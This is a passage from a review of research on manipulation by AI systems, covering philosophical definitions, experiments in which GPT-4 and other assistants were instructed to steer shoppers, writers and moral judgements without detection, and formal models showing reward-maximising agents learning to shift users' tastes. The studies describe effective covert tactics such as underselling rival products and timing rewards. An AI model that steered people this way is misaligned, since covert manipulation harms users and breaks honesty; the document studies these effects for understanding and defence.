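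This view applies to the learned caption if the company should have foreseen the risk, and nobody has to prove an intention or explain how a network works. But Graff offers mainly illustrative examples and leaves a fuller review of the evidence to later work, whereas doctors have measured what asbestos does to people. His comparison also requires that curated feeds endanger autonomy more than everyday life does, which needs evidence too.

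### Four dimensions of manipulation by AI

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation vary, but does not choose a definition. It discusses how one might measure each dimension in a system whose designers did not mean it to manipulate anyone.

- Incentives: the system has an incentive to change a person if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can draw a diagram of causes and check whether a path runs from the system's actions, through the person, to the reward. For Mara's app, the path would run from the caption, through her mood, to an approved order.
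- Intent: the system's behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about how it will affect some objective. Carroll and colleagues claim nothing here about whether the system has a mind.
- Covertness: the person is unaware, to some degree, of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: on one proposal, the person would have been better off on balance if the system had not acted.

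A system may have an incentive to manipulate people without having learned to act on it. Requiring intent is meant to limit the definition to systems that reliably act on such incentives. One possible test is to change how people respond and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. If customers grew tired of the failed-week caption and the software soon found another that worked on the same evenings, that would suggest intent. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it to require. If the definition left out intent, a harmful caption that the software tried once while exploring could count as manipulation.

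Covertness is hard to measure for a different reason. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed an influence, but people may misunderstand how the system works, and being asked may prompt them to say yes. Harm, like a threat, has to be judged against a baseline. If Mara would otherwise have ordered a salty pizza, the caption may have left her healthier. Some researchers avoid judging harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues point out that this definition would include a program that reorders maths exercises to help a willing pupil learn.

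Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. The rival's colleague seems to fit neither description. She knows what he is doing and does not agree to it, but he never threatens her or removes her option of staying sober. He gets his way through a weakness that her knowledge does not remove. The labelled caption may work on Mara in the same way, so this gap in the argument matters for any rule that relies on disclosure.

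### Whether a manipulated user can be autonomous

Susser and colleagues object to manipulation mainly because they think it threatens autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. If so, evidence that a device manipulates its users is not enough to conclude that they have lost autonomy.

Klenk and Hancock's main example is an imaginary app called Breakthrough, whose creator wants people to live by their own judgment. It reminds users of their goals, shows them how social expectations may have shaped those goals, and encourages them to reconsider, partly on the basis of reasons its algorithm rates as good. A user called Cordula stops seeing several old friends, whose company now seems merely conventional, and starts training for a triathlon. She can assess her own motives and respond to a wide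 range of reasons, so she is autonomous on both theories discussed in the paper. Yet Klenk and Hancock think the app has manipulated her, because it seems to have an overpowering influence on her life.

This example is not very convincing, because the app probably does not manipulate Cordula. It works by showing her reasons, so its influence is not careless in the sense Klenk defined two years later. Nothing in the story suggests that the influence is hidden either. Readers may feel uneasy because she has dropped her friends or relies so heavily on one app, but neither is enough to make the app manipulative.

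Klenk and Hancock also argue more generally that a plausible theory of autonomy must allow for some manipulation in an autonomous person's past. If Mara approves of her taste for lentils, we can ask what led her to approve of it, then what led to that, and so on. Manipulation might have entered at any step, and a theory that required every step to be free of it would count hardly anyone as autonomous.

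That argument works against theories on which autonomy depends on how people reflect and respond to reasons, but not in the same way against Raz, who included independence from manipulation in his definition of autonomy. On his account, someone cannot be fully autonomous while a device is manipulating them, though the loss may be tiny if autonomy comes in degrees, as Danaher prefers to think. Klenk and Hancock are therefore right that anyone who alleges a serious loss needs evidence of its size.

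### What a device ought to be like

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that present AI systems cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone, because they are not moral agents and so have no duties. But such systems can still be defective, as a clock is if it does not show the time, whereas a river can block someone's way without being defective. Laitinen and Sahlgren call the standard that a clock should meet an "ought-to-be" norm, and distinguish it from "ought-to-do" norms for how moral agents should act. They argue that AI systems ought to be such that they do not hinder human autonomy.

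Norms for artefacts create duties for people. Clockmakers ought to make clocks that work, sellers ought to warn customers about unreliable ones, and someone arranging to meet a friend ought to mention that her own clock is slow. Laitinen and Sahlgren similarly divide responsibility for AI systems among engineers, sellers, users, maintenance staff and legislators. To decide what a system should be like, they ask what a moral agent in its place would owe to the people affected. A human dietitian ought not to exploit Mara's tiredness to earn a commission, so Mara's assistant ought not to work that way either. They also hold that any prompt should be openly declarable, known and accepted when somebody asks about it.

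This approach makes the question of the software's intentions less urgent. The learned caption makes the assistant defective, and the company has a duty to look for such defects and repair them. Mara has some responsibility as a user, but she can do little about a pattern she cannot see. The approach still needs a definition of manipulation. Laitinen and Sahlgren include among their norms that a system ought not to manipulate people, and engineers cannot build a system to meet that norm until somebody decides whether the labelled caption counts as manipulation.

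### The assistant on each account

The table applies the main accounts to the four versions of Mara's assistant.

| Account | Deliberate caption | Learned caption | Labelled caption | Salt figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues: hidden, intended and exploits a weakness | Yes | No, unless somebody intended it | No | No |
| Klenk: disregards whether it reveals reasons | Yes | Yes, by the company | Yes | No |
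| *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*: bypasses judgement and is there partly for that reason | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it still bypasses her judgement | No |
| *Manipulation and the AI Act*: intention, incentive and deniability | Yes | No, unless somebody intended it | No, since the company admits its purpose | No |
| Carroll and colleagues: four dimensions, with covertness probably required | Yes, if the stew leaves her worse off | Depends on the evidence of intent and harm | Probably not | No |
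| Graff: predictable and avoidable risk to autonomy | Wrongful, whatever its name | Wrongful, if the company should have foreseen it | Wrongful, if the risk remains | Not wrongful |

On every definition in the table, a company manipulates a customer if it deliberately hides a harmful influence that works through her tiredness. On Graff's view, that wrongs her whether or not it is called manipulation. None of the definitions counts it as manipulation to show her accurate information because it helps her to choose. They disagree about the learned caption because they disagree about whether manipulation has to be intended, and about the labelled caption mostly because they disagree about whether it has to be hidden. None of them implies that a company is blameless whenever it doesn't manipulate its customers, since it can still wrong them through carelessness.

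## Experiments on influence that users fail to notice

To test whether a device influences people without their noticing, an experiment has to measure both how much the device changed their choices or beliefs and how many of them noticed, but many experiments measure only the change.

Suppose Mara's company shows the "failed week" caption to a thousand randomly chosen customers and a plain caption to another thousand. In the first group 450 people order the stew, and in the second 300 do, so the caption adds about 150 orders. The company then asks the first group whether anything on the screen was pushing them towards the stew, and 200 say yes. All 150 of the steered customers might be among those 200, and most of the other 800 did what they would have done anyway, so the company can't count the 800 as people steered without their knowledge. If only 50 had said yes, the caption must have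 steered at least 100 people who did not notice. The share of people who noticed therefore means little unless it is compared with the share who changed their choice.

### Search rankings and familiar faces

Some early experiments concerned elections. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson showed people search results ordered to favour one political candidate, because people tend to give more weight to what comes first. Agudo and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, cite this work as evidence that a biased order can win votes covertly, and add that people subject to such methods may still feel they decided freely.

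Agudo and Matute's own four experiments gave more mixed results. Participants answered dummy personality questions and all received the same report, presented as personal. They then saw photographs of invented politicians or dating candidates, and rated from 1 to 9 how willing they would be to vote for or message each person. For some participants, four of the eight faces had a badge showing more than 90% compatibility. For others, the program had already shown four of the faces several times, because people tend to like what looks familiar.

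Psychologists often express such effects as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The badge made people more willing to vote for a politician in both experiments that tested it (*d* = 0.56 and 0.49), but repetition had no reliable effect on voting (0.11 and 0.26). With dating candidates, repetition had a reliable effect (0.24 and 0.41) and the badge did not (0.24 and 0.21). Agudo and Matute conclude that political choices are more open to explicit recommendation and dating choices to covert influence. The first dating experiment gives this contrast little support, because repetition and the badge had the same *d* of 0.24, even though only the effect of repetition was statistically significant.

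Here "covert" describes the method rather than what participants noticed. Agudo and Matute did not intend to keep participants unaware of the repetition, because earlier research had found that familiarity also influences people who know they have seen something before. A participant could have recognised a face on its fifth appearance, realised that the program kept showing it, and still liked it better.

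### Assistants that steer buyers

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) measured how a shopping assistant affected people's choices and whether they noticed its influence, in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. The 528 British participants had ten minutes to ask the assistant, which ran on the language model GPT-4, about two novels by Haruki Murakami, and then said which they would want to buy. The researchers told the assistant to promote *Norwegian Wood* to some participants and *Kafka on the Shore* to the others by playing up one book's strengths and playing down its weaknesses, without lying.

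One participant told the assistant that they liked fantasy and crime novels most. The assistant was promoting *Norwegian Wood*, which is neither. It replied that *Kafka on the Shore*, where cats talk and fish fall from the sky, was closer to fantasy, but suggested that it was exciting to try new genres. When the participant agreed, it praised their adventurous spirit and recommended *Norwegian Wood* again. It recommended the same book to another participant, who preferred character-driven stories to magical ones, and gave that preference as the reason. The assistant adapted its argument to each participant's tastes but did not change its recommendation.

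Werner and colleagues estimate that about 36% of participants would have chosen the other book if the assistant had pushed that one. Each participant chose only once, so this figure comes from comparing the two groups. The experiment had no group with a neutral assistant, because they assumed its result would fall between the other two. If it fell exactly halfway, steering in either direction would change the choices of about 18% of people.

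Participants then said whether they thought the assistant had been trying to influence them and, if so, towards which book. They earned a £2 bonus if they got both answers right. About 39% did not notice the steering, and nearly all of the other 61% named the right book. The instructions had already told participants that the assistant acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, so more people might miss the steering in a real shop that gave no such warning. Because of the warning, the experiment also could not test whether people know whose interest an assistant serves.

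The assistant clearly influenced even the people who noticed what it was doing. Its effect seemed stronger on those who did not notice, but the evidence for that difference was weak (*p* = 0.09). The two groups were also not randomly assigned, so those who noticed may have differed in other ways, such as how closely they read. Still, the result supports Klenk's claim that influence can work without being hidden, and suggests that a label on Mara's caption might not weaken the caption's influence much.

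*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a more realistic shop and newer models. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and participants expected to receive the book they picked. A randomly chosen fifth of the displayed books were sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants used either a search page or a chat assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

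Afterwards, participants said whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column of the table gives the proportion of the books each participant named that were sponsored, averaged over all participants. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
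| Chat with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Position alone had very little effect. Choices on the search page were not reliably different from blind choice, and moving the sponsored books into a chat made no significant difference. These results suggest that not every biased ranking has a strong influence, although picking a novel is unlike reading about a candidate in an election.

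Instructing the model to persuade raised the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over the neutral chat, but only 22.3% reported any bias. Even if everyone who reported bias was also persuaded, about 12 in 100 participants must have chosen a sponsored book because of the persuasion without reporting that they noticed it. The true number is probably higher, since some people may have noticed the bias and resisted it. The version that hid its intent changed about 14% of choices, and 14.6% of its users reported bias, so the totals cannot prove that it influenced anyone without their noticing, although it very likely did.

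The assistants seldom made things up. Outright false claims were only about three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books. But the persuading assistant wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book, and often added caveats to the others or described them flatly. Caveats and flat descriptions correlated most strongly with successful persuasion, though they may not have caused it, since the models chose their own tactics. Readers would find this method hard to spot because they would have to notice that the assistant had undersold a book they might otherwise have liked, which is close to Mara's position with the bean soup.

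The warning and labels lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues also ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, so they compared people recruited at different times. The score of 35.1% on the question about bias is suspiciously low given that the books were labelled. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen the word "Sponsored" without connecting it to whether the assistant was biased. If so, some people who reported no bias knew which books the shop was promoting, and the question undercounted them.

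Finally, participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion produced genuine conviction. It may equally mean that most participants cared little about their choice, since about two-thirds of them preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. Finding out about the influence led a few people to reject the book they had chosen. When the researchers revealed the sponsored books and the purpose of the experiment, the share keeping their book fell by about five points in each of the persuading versions and by an insignificant 1.2 points on the search page.

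### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Influence on opinions is harder to spot when the software seems only to be helping someone type. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. For the others, a GPT-3 assistant suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers set it to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. Participants could accept the suggested words, ask for new ones or keep typing.

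Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue in their posts for the view its suggestions supported. Convenience accounted for some of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished quickly. But the effect persisted among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

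The effect on people's opinions was smaller. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The *d* was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. With a *d* of 0.2, a person picked at random from the group with the higher average would score higher than a person picked at random from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

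Jakesch and colleagues tested whether participants noticed the assistant's influence by asking if they agreed with two statements. The first was that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of participants who shared the assistant's opinion disagreed, compared with 30% of those who did not share it. The second was that the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. About 34% of participants who shared its opinion agreed, compared with about 20% of those who did not share it. Participants who shared the assistant's opinion were therefore more likely to say it had influenced them, even though it had less need to change their minds, perhaps because they accepted more of its suggestions.

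Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants were often unaware of both the assistant's opinion and its influence. The evidence that they missed its opinion is fairly good. Independent judges found that 86% of the full sentences it suggested took the intended side, yet more than half of the participants who disagreed with it still called the suggestions "balanced and reasonable." Some of them may have noticed the slant but accepted that wording because they found the suggestions reasonable.

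The evidence that participants failed to notice the assistant's influence is weaker. If the assistant moved the share of favourable answers from 35% to 45%, most people's opinions may not have changed, and many of those who said it had not affected their thinking could have been right. Their denials are harder to believe for the posts, where the effect was much larger. It is also somewhat uncertain which participants disagreed with the assistant, because Jakesch and colleagues waited until afterwards to ask what they had believed beforehand, and the assistant had slightly shifted those answers too.

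Some of the same researchers followed this up in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Science Advances*. In two experiments with 2,582 people, biased suggestions again moved participants' attitudes towards the position the suggestions favoured, and most participants were unaware of the bias. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and whether felons should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The repeated effect is notable because people may hold firmer views on these topics than on the general merits of social media.

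Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when participants did not accept the suggested text. Warnings about possible bias or misinformation reportedly did not meaningfully reduce the effect. These details deserve less weight than figures from the experimenters because they come from a brief news summary. But the result on warnings agrees with what Salvi and colleagues found for labels, using a different task and different software.

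### Moral advice and hidden aims

People can know they are getting advice, and from whom, and still misjudge how much it influences them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested this in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, using the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. The sacrifice means switching the trolley to another track in one version and pushing a large stranger off a bridge in the other. ChatGPT had produced arguments both for and against the sacrifice, depending on how the researchers worded the question. Each participant read one of these answers before making a judgement. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT had written it and others that it came from a moral advisor.

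The advice changed judgements in both versions of the problem, and in the bridge version the majority judgement depended on which advice people read. The effect did not differ significantly when people knew that the advice came from a chatbot. Krügel and colleagues had no group without advice, so they compared people who read opposite recommendations.

They then asked participants whether they would have judged the same way without the advice, and 80% said yes. That figure alone doesn't show that participants missed the influence, because it would be correct if the advice had changed one judgement in five. Comparing the two groups gives better evidence. The advice was assigned at random, so without it the groups should have judged much alike. If participants could tell how much the advice had influenced them, the judgements they said they would have made without it should also have been much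 alike. Instead, these answers differed between the groups, in most cases by as much as their actual judgements did. The exception was the bridge problem with the supposed moral advisor, where people seem to have allowed for some of the influence.

Participants were more likely to see influence in others than in themselves. Only 67% thought that other people would have made the same judgement without the advice. If people expect advice to influence mainly others, they have little reason to guard against it themselves.

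The main weakness is that the researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could say afterwards both who had advised them and what the advice was. They had announced this rule in advance and had a good reason for it, since they wanted to study people who had understood the advice. But people who could not remember the advice may have been less affected by it, so the result may not hold for inattentive users. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found limits to the effect in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but it had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect.

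Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave the software a harmful goal. Their 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem came with four possible answers, one good and three harmful. Participants rated the answers, discussed them with an agent running on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. There were three agents:

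- a helpful agent with instructions to serve the user;
- an agent with a hidden goal, which earned 100 points for getting the user to prefer one particular harmful answer, 50 for either of the others and none for the good one;
- an agent with the same hidden goal and a list of manipulative tactics from psychology, such as flattery-like charm and guilt trips.

When making purchases, participants moved to a harmful answer in 61.4% of cases after talking to the agent with only a hidden goal, and in 28.3% after talking to the helpful agent. The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% instead, so the difference is either about 33 or about 27 percentage points. For emotional problems, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Adding the list of tactics did not measurably increase these rates in either setting.

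Sabour and colleagues counted the participants who mentioned possible ulterior motives in their comments, but did not ask them whether they had noticed anything. For purchases, 13.2% mentioned such motives with the agent that had only a hidden goal, 28.9% with the agent that also had extra tactics, and none with the helpful agent. For emotional problems, the figures were 8.1%, 9.7% and 2.5%, which did not differ reliably. These are minimum figures, since someone can be suspicious without writing it down. Sabour and colleagues also treat high helpfulness ratings as a sign that people were unaware, but a customer can find a car salesman helpful while knowing that he wants to sell her a car.

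The tactics may have made the agent easier to detect without making it more persuasive. This is plausible because people recognize guilt trips and false urgency from bad salesmen. But each group had only about forty people, so the difference between 13.2% and 28.9% is about six participants.

Evidence about physical robots is thinner. HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, a guide to values in robot design, describes a study of a companion robot for people drinking alone. Participants complied with the robot's suggestions more when it was engaging than when it tried to moderate their drinking. This result does not show whether the drinkers noticed what influenced them.

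### Limits of the evidence

Most of these choices had few consequences. Participants did not have to push a stranger off a bridge, buy a Murakami novel or make the bad purchases that Sabour and colleagues' agents steered them toward. Salvi and colleagues came closest to a real decision, but even there most people gave up the book for a dollar. Benn and Lazar argued that people are harder to sway when more is at stake, and none of these experiments can test that.

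Participants also used each device for only one session and gave their opinions soon afterwards, so the results do not show whether the changes lasted. Mara uses her assistant every evening. Over a year she might come to trust it and check less, or she might learn that the dinners it recommends enthusiastically are usually expensive. Salvi and colleagues recognise both possibilities. Which one occurs matters a great deal for Danaher's argument that software changes too quickly for people to learn its tricks.

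In all of these experiments on assistants that write or sell, researchers deliberately set up the bias. They established that current software can steer people when somebody asks it to, but not how often companies ask. Experiments inside real products show influence in actual use. Agudo and Matute describe one on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 American congressional election, in which pictures of friends who had already voted brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 indirectly. The direct effect was only about one user in a thousand, but that is large for an election. However, the experiment counted votes and did not measure whether people noticed what had influenced them.

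Werner and colleagues, Salvi and colleagues, and Sabour and colleagues also did not compare their software with a human salesperson. A good bookseller on commission might also have got many customers to choose a sponsored title without noticing the influence. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) consider whether such software may add little to what human persuaders already achieve, or whether arguments for opposite sides may cancel out. Arguments are more likely to cancel out in politics than in Mara's kitchen, where only one company's software recommends dinner.

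Jones and Bergen also doubt that a sharp line separates rational persuasion from manipulation, for instance when someone selects true facts to support a case. Some participants may have chosen the book the assistant pushed because they learned something true about it that appealed to them. A count of everyone who changed their choice includes these participants, although few people would say the assistant had wronged them.

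The measures of awareness are probably the weakest part of the evidence. Researchers usually asked about influence only after the task, and Carroll and colleagues warned that the question itself may prompt people to say yes. In the two versions of Salvi and colleagues' shop that relied on position, the few people who reported bias named the right books little more often than chance. Some people who say they noticed an influence are therefore guessing, while others know about it but do not call it bias. Experimenters could correct for the guesses by asking the same question of people who had used a neutral assistant and subtracting their false alarms. Werner and colleagues could not do this because they had no such group.

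### What each study tested

A user may miss an influence altogether, not know how it works, underrate its strength or be wrong about whose interest it serves. The studies in the table mostly tested whether participants noticed the influence at all. Krügel and colleagues gave the clearest evidence on whether users underrate its strength, and only the comments Sabour and colleagues collected are relevant to whether users misjudge whose interest it serves. None of the studies tested whether participants understood how the influence worked. For example, a reader in Salvi and colleagues' shop might have noticed the assistant's enthusiasm for one book but missed its faint praise for the rest.

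| Study | Effect | Share who noticed | Kind of ignorance tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werner and colleagues | About 36% would choose the other book if the steering were reversed | 61% | Missing the influence |
| Salvi and colleagues, open persuasion | 61.2% chose a sponsored book, against 26.8% with a neutral chat | 22.3% reported bias | Missing the influence |
| Salvi and colleagues, hidden persuasion | 40.7%, against 26.8% | 14.6% reported bias | Missing the influence |
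| Jakesch and colleagues | Small shift in opinion (*d* about 0.2) | 10% to 30% denied that the suggestions were balanced; about 20% to 34% felt influenced | Missing the influence; partly its strength |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | About half a point on a five-point scale, according to a news summary | A minority | Missing the influence |
| Krügel and colleagues | Advice changed judgements in both dilemmas and reversed the majority in one | 80% said they would have judged the same without it | Underrating its strength |
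| Sabour and colleagues, purchases | Harmful shifts in about 60% of cases, against 28% or 36% with a helpful agent | 13.2% to 28.9% raised suspicions unprompted | Missing the influence; partly whose interest it served |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional problems | Harmful shifts in about 42% of cases, against 12.8% | 8.1% to 9.7% raised suspicions unprompted | Missing the influence; partly whose interest it served |

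## How a device can learn to steer without being told to

The shopping assistants that promoted one novel over another did so because researchers had instructed them to. Software can also learn to steer people without being instructed to, if its designers reward it for how users respond. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes how this can happen with "intelligent software agents", which are programs that pursue a goal using a model of their surroundings and revise the model as they go. News recommenders, video games and fitness trackers can all fit this description. Their surroundings include a person, and they score well only if that person does certain things.

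### A reward that depends on the user

The interaction is a loop much like Yeung's hypernudge. The agent picks an action, the user responds, and her response updates the agent's model of her and determines the agent's reward.

In the simplest version, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

*EU*(*a*, *s*) = Σ *P*(*s′* | *a*, *s*) *U*(*a*, *s′*)

Here *s* is the present situation, *a* is the action, *P* is the probability that a new situation *s′* follows, and *U* is what *s′* would be worth to the agent. The sum is over every *s′* that might follow.

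Suppose Mara's company earns 0.50 on any dinner and an extra 1.00 on the branded stew. If she would order the bean soup with probability 0.7 and the stew with probability 0.4, showing her the soup earns the company an average of 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.35, and showing her the stew earns 0.4 × 1.50 = 0.60. The app therefore shows the stew, even though she likes the soup better and nobody wrote a rule against showing it. Google's advertising system makes a similar calculation when it considers both what advertisers will pay for a click and how likely this user is to click.

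Real systems often skip the full calculation and simply keep whatever earned reward, which is how Mara's app could arrive at the learned caption.

The feedback is also ambiguous, because software can easily record a click but not the reason for it. Burr and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini, who compared popular and unpopular articles from six news outlets and inferred which headlines and summaries attracted readers. When they applied the BBC audience's apparent tastes to 33 outlets, three tabloids scored above the BBC. Burr and colleagues suggest that such software may learn what users "cannot resist" instead of what they want. The result fits that explanation, but readers may click on the BBC's most dramatic headlines and still prefer its reporting.

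### What the agent can change

Burr and colleagues classify influence by the part of the user's decision that it affects.

| Form of influence | What it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The actions open to the user | A site makes her watch a promotional video first |
| Deception | What she believes she will get | A misleading headline attracts her click |
| Trading | The benefits, to both sides' advantage | A recommender finds her a useful article and earns a click |
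| Nudging | Her mental shortcuts | A site selects one option in advance |

They count both trading and nudging as persuasion, which makes the term broader than offering reasons. Their idea of coercion is also broad, since many philosophers would call the compulsory video part of an exchange, not a threat. They do not list manipulation separately, but Klenk, in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, uses their framework to argue that some of these agents manipulate users.

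All four forms can work on someone whose tastes and beliefs stay the same. Burr and colleagues also describe "second-order effects", in which prolonged use changes the person. A reader who clicks on political articles may get more extreme ones, adopt more extreme beliefs and then click on even more extreme articles. A site's unpredictable rewards may also make someone want to visit it more often. Burr and colleagues raise the possibility of addiction but acknowledge that the evidence was insufficient to settle it.

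A loop grows when each use leaves the user wanting more, as when one video makes the viewer want another. If the device satisfies the need instead, as a search engine does by answering a question, the interaction ends.

### Ten evenings with two dinners

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put changing preferences into a formal model. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that repeatedly acts, changes its situation and collects rewards. Ordinarily, one fixed function determines the rewards. Their version has five parts:

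- *S*, the possible situations;
- Θ, the user's possible "cognitive states", which cover her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations;
- *A*, the agent's possible actions;
- *T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that an action leads to a new situation *and* a new cognitive state;
- *R_θ*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the reward as a user in state *θ* would judge it.

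An agent that collects its reward from the user round by round maximises the expected value of

*R_θ₀* + *R_θ₁* + … + *R_θ(H−1)*

over *H* rounds, a number called the horizon. Each round counts according to the taste she has in that round, even if the agent's earlier actions produced that taste.

In a small example, Mara's app shows her one dinner each evening and earns one point whenever she accepts. She accepts option A, a rice salad, with probability 0.6 every time. For option B, a lentil stew, the probability starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1 with each showing, up to 0.9, whether or not she orders it. Her relevant cognitive state is then *k*, the number of times she has already seen the stew, and she accepts it with probability *q*(*k*) = min(0.4 + 0.1*k*, 0.9).

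With *n* evenings left, the most points a planner can expect is

*V_n*(*k*) = max{0.6 + *V_(n−1)*(*k*), *q*(*k*) + *V_(n−1)*(*k* + 1)}

where *V*₀ is zero. The first option shows the salad and leaves her taste alone. The second shows the stew and moves her taste one step.

| Evenings in total | Expected acceptances, always A | Expected acceptances, always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
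| 4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

Over ten evenings the planner shows only the stew, because even the best mixture, nine stews and one salad, yields less, at 7.2. Compared with showing only the salad, the planner scores lower on each of the first two evenings, but its total draws level after five and is ahead from the sixth. An agent rewarded only for tonight's response compares 0.6 for the salad with 0.4 for the stew and shows the salad. Because the salad leaves her taste unchanged, the agent faces the same choice the next evening and never shows the stew.

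Mara could refuse every evening, and the app never lied to her or threatened her. On the first evening she was more likely to accept the salad, but by the tenth she was more likely to accept the stew. The company had asked only for acceptances, but changing her taste was the best way to get them.

Her taste changes unusually easily in this example. In Agudo and Matute's experiments, repetition had at most a modest effect. But a smaller effect would only delay the gain. If each showing added 0.01 instead of 0.1, the planner would break even after 41 evenings, which is not long for an app that someone uses daily. If the showings had no effect, the planner would stay with the salad. The incentive therefore depends on how easily a system can change people, as Carroll and colleagues noted in their earlier paper on the four dimensions of manipulation.

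Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for a user with two possible tastes, when a change from one to the other is permanent. If the agent can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without it, it has an incentive to make the change when its horizon is long enough. In Mara's case, the long-run average is 0.9 after the change and 0.6 without it.

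### A short horizon helps only sometimes

Software rewarded only for the next response can still end up steering its user after a few random choices. Many learning systems occasionally try a random option to gather data. If the app in the dinner example happened to show Mara the stew three times, her chance of accepting it would reach 0.7, and even the agent with a one-evening horizon would then show it every night.

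Some influence is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement today but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. An agent with a horizon of one always chooses clickbait because it ignores that later loss, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. They report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

A longer horizon can therefore reveal the drawbacks of some kinds of influence, but it also makes slower kinds possible and worthwhile. A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. Suppose each version of Mara's app maximises tonight's orders, but every month the company keeps whichever version retained the most customers. Although the software plans only for tonight, the company's selection favours versions whose influence keeps customers over a month.

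### People steered in the laboratory

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a learning system could learn to influence real people in this way. Training directly on people would have taken too long, so they first fitted a neural network to records of how people behaved in a simple task. They then trained a second system, the "adversary", to steer that network, and tested the adversary on new participants.

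In one task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face when a choice earned a reward. The adversary decided beforehand which squares would give a reward on each turn, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. Its goal was to make people prefer one square. The 157 participants chose that square 70% of the time.

The adversary did this by timing the rewards. At first, it rewarded the target square often. Once a participant had settled on that square, the adversary used up the other square's rewards on turns when the participant was unlikely to choose it. When a participant strayed from the target, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. The screen accurately reported the outcomes of the participants' choices, so the adversary steered them without telling them anything false.

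The adversary needed a good model of the people it was steering. An adversary trained on human data got the human stand-in to choose the target 76% of the time, compared with 58% for one trained against a standard learning algorithm. This supports the worry that detailed records of users' behaviour make steering easier.

In another task, participants had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. By rearranging when the rare symbols appeared, the adversary raised the average number of mistakes over 350 turns from 9.5 to 11.7. It used a fixed plan that did not adapt to each participant's responses.

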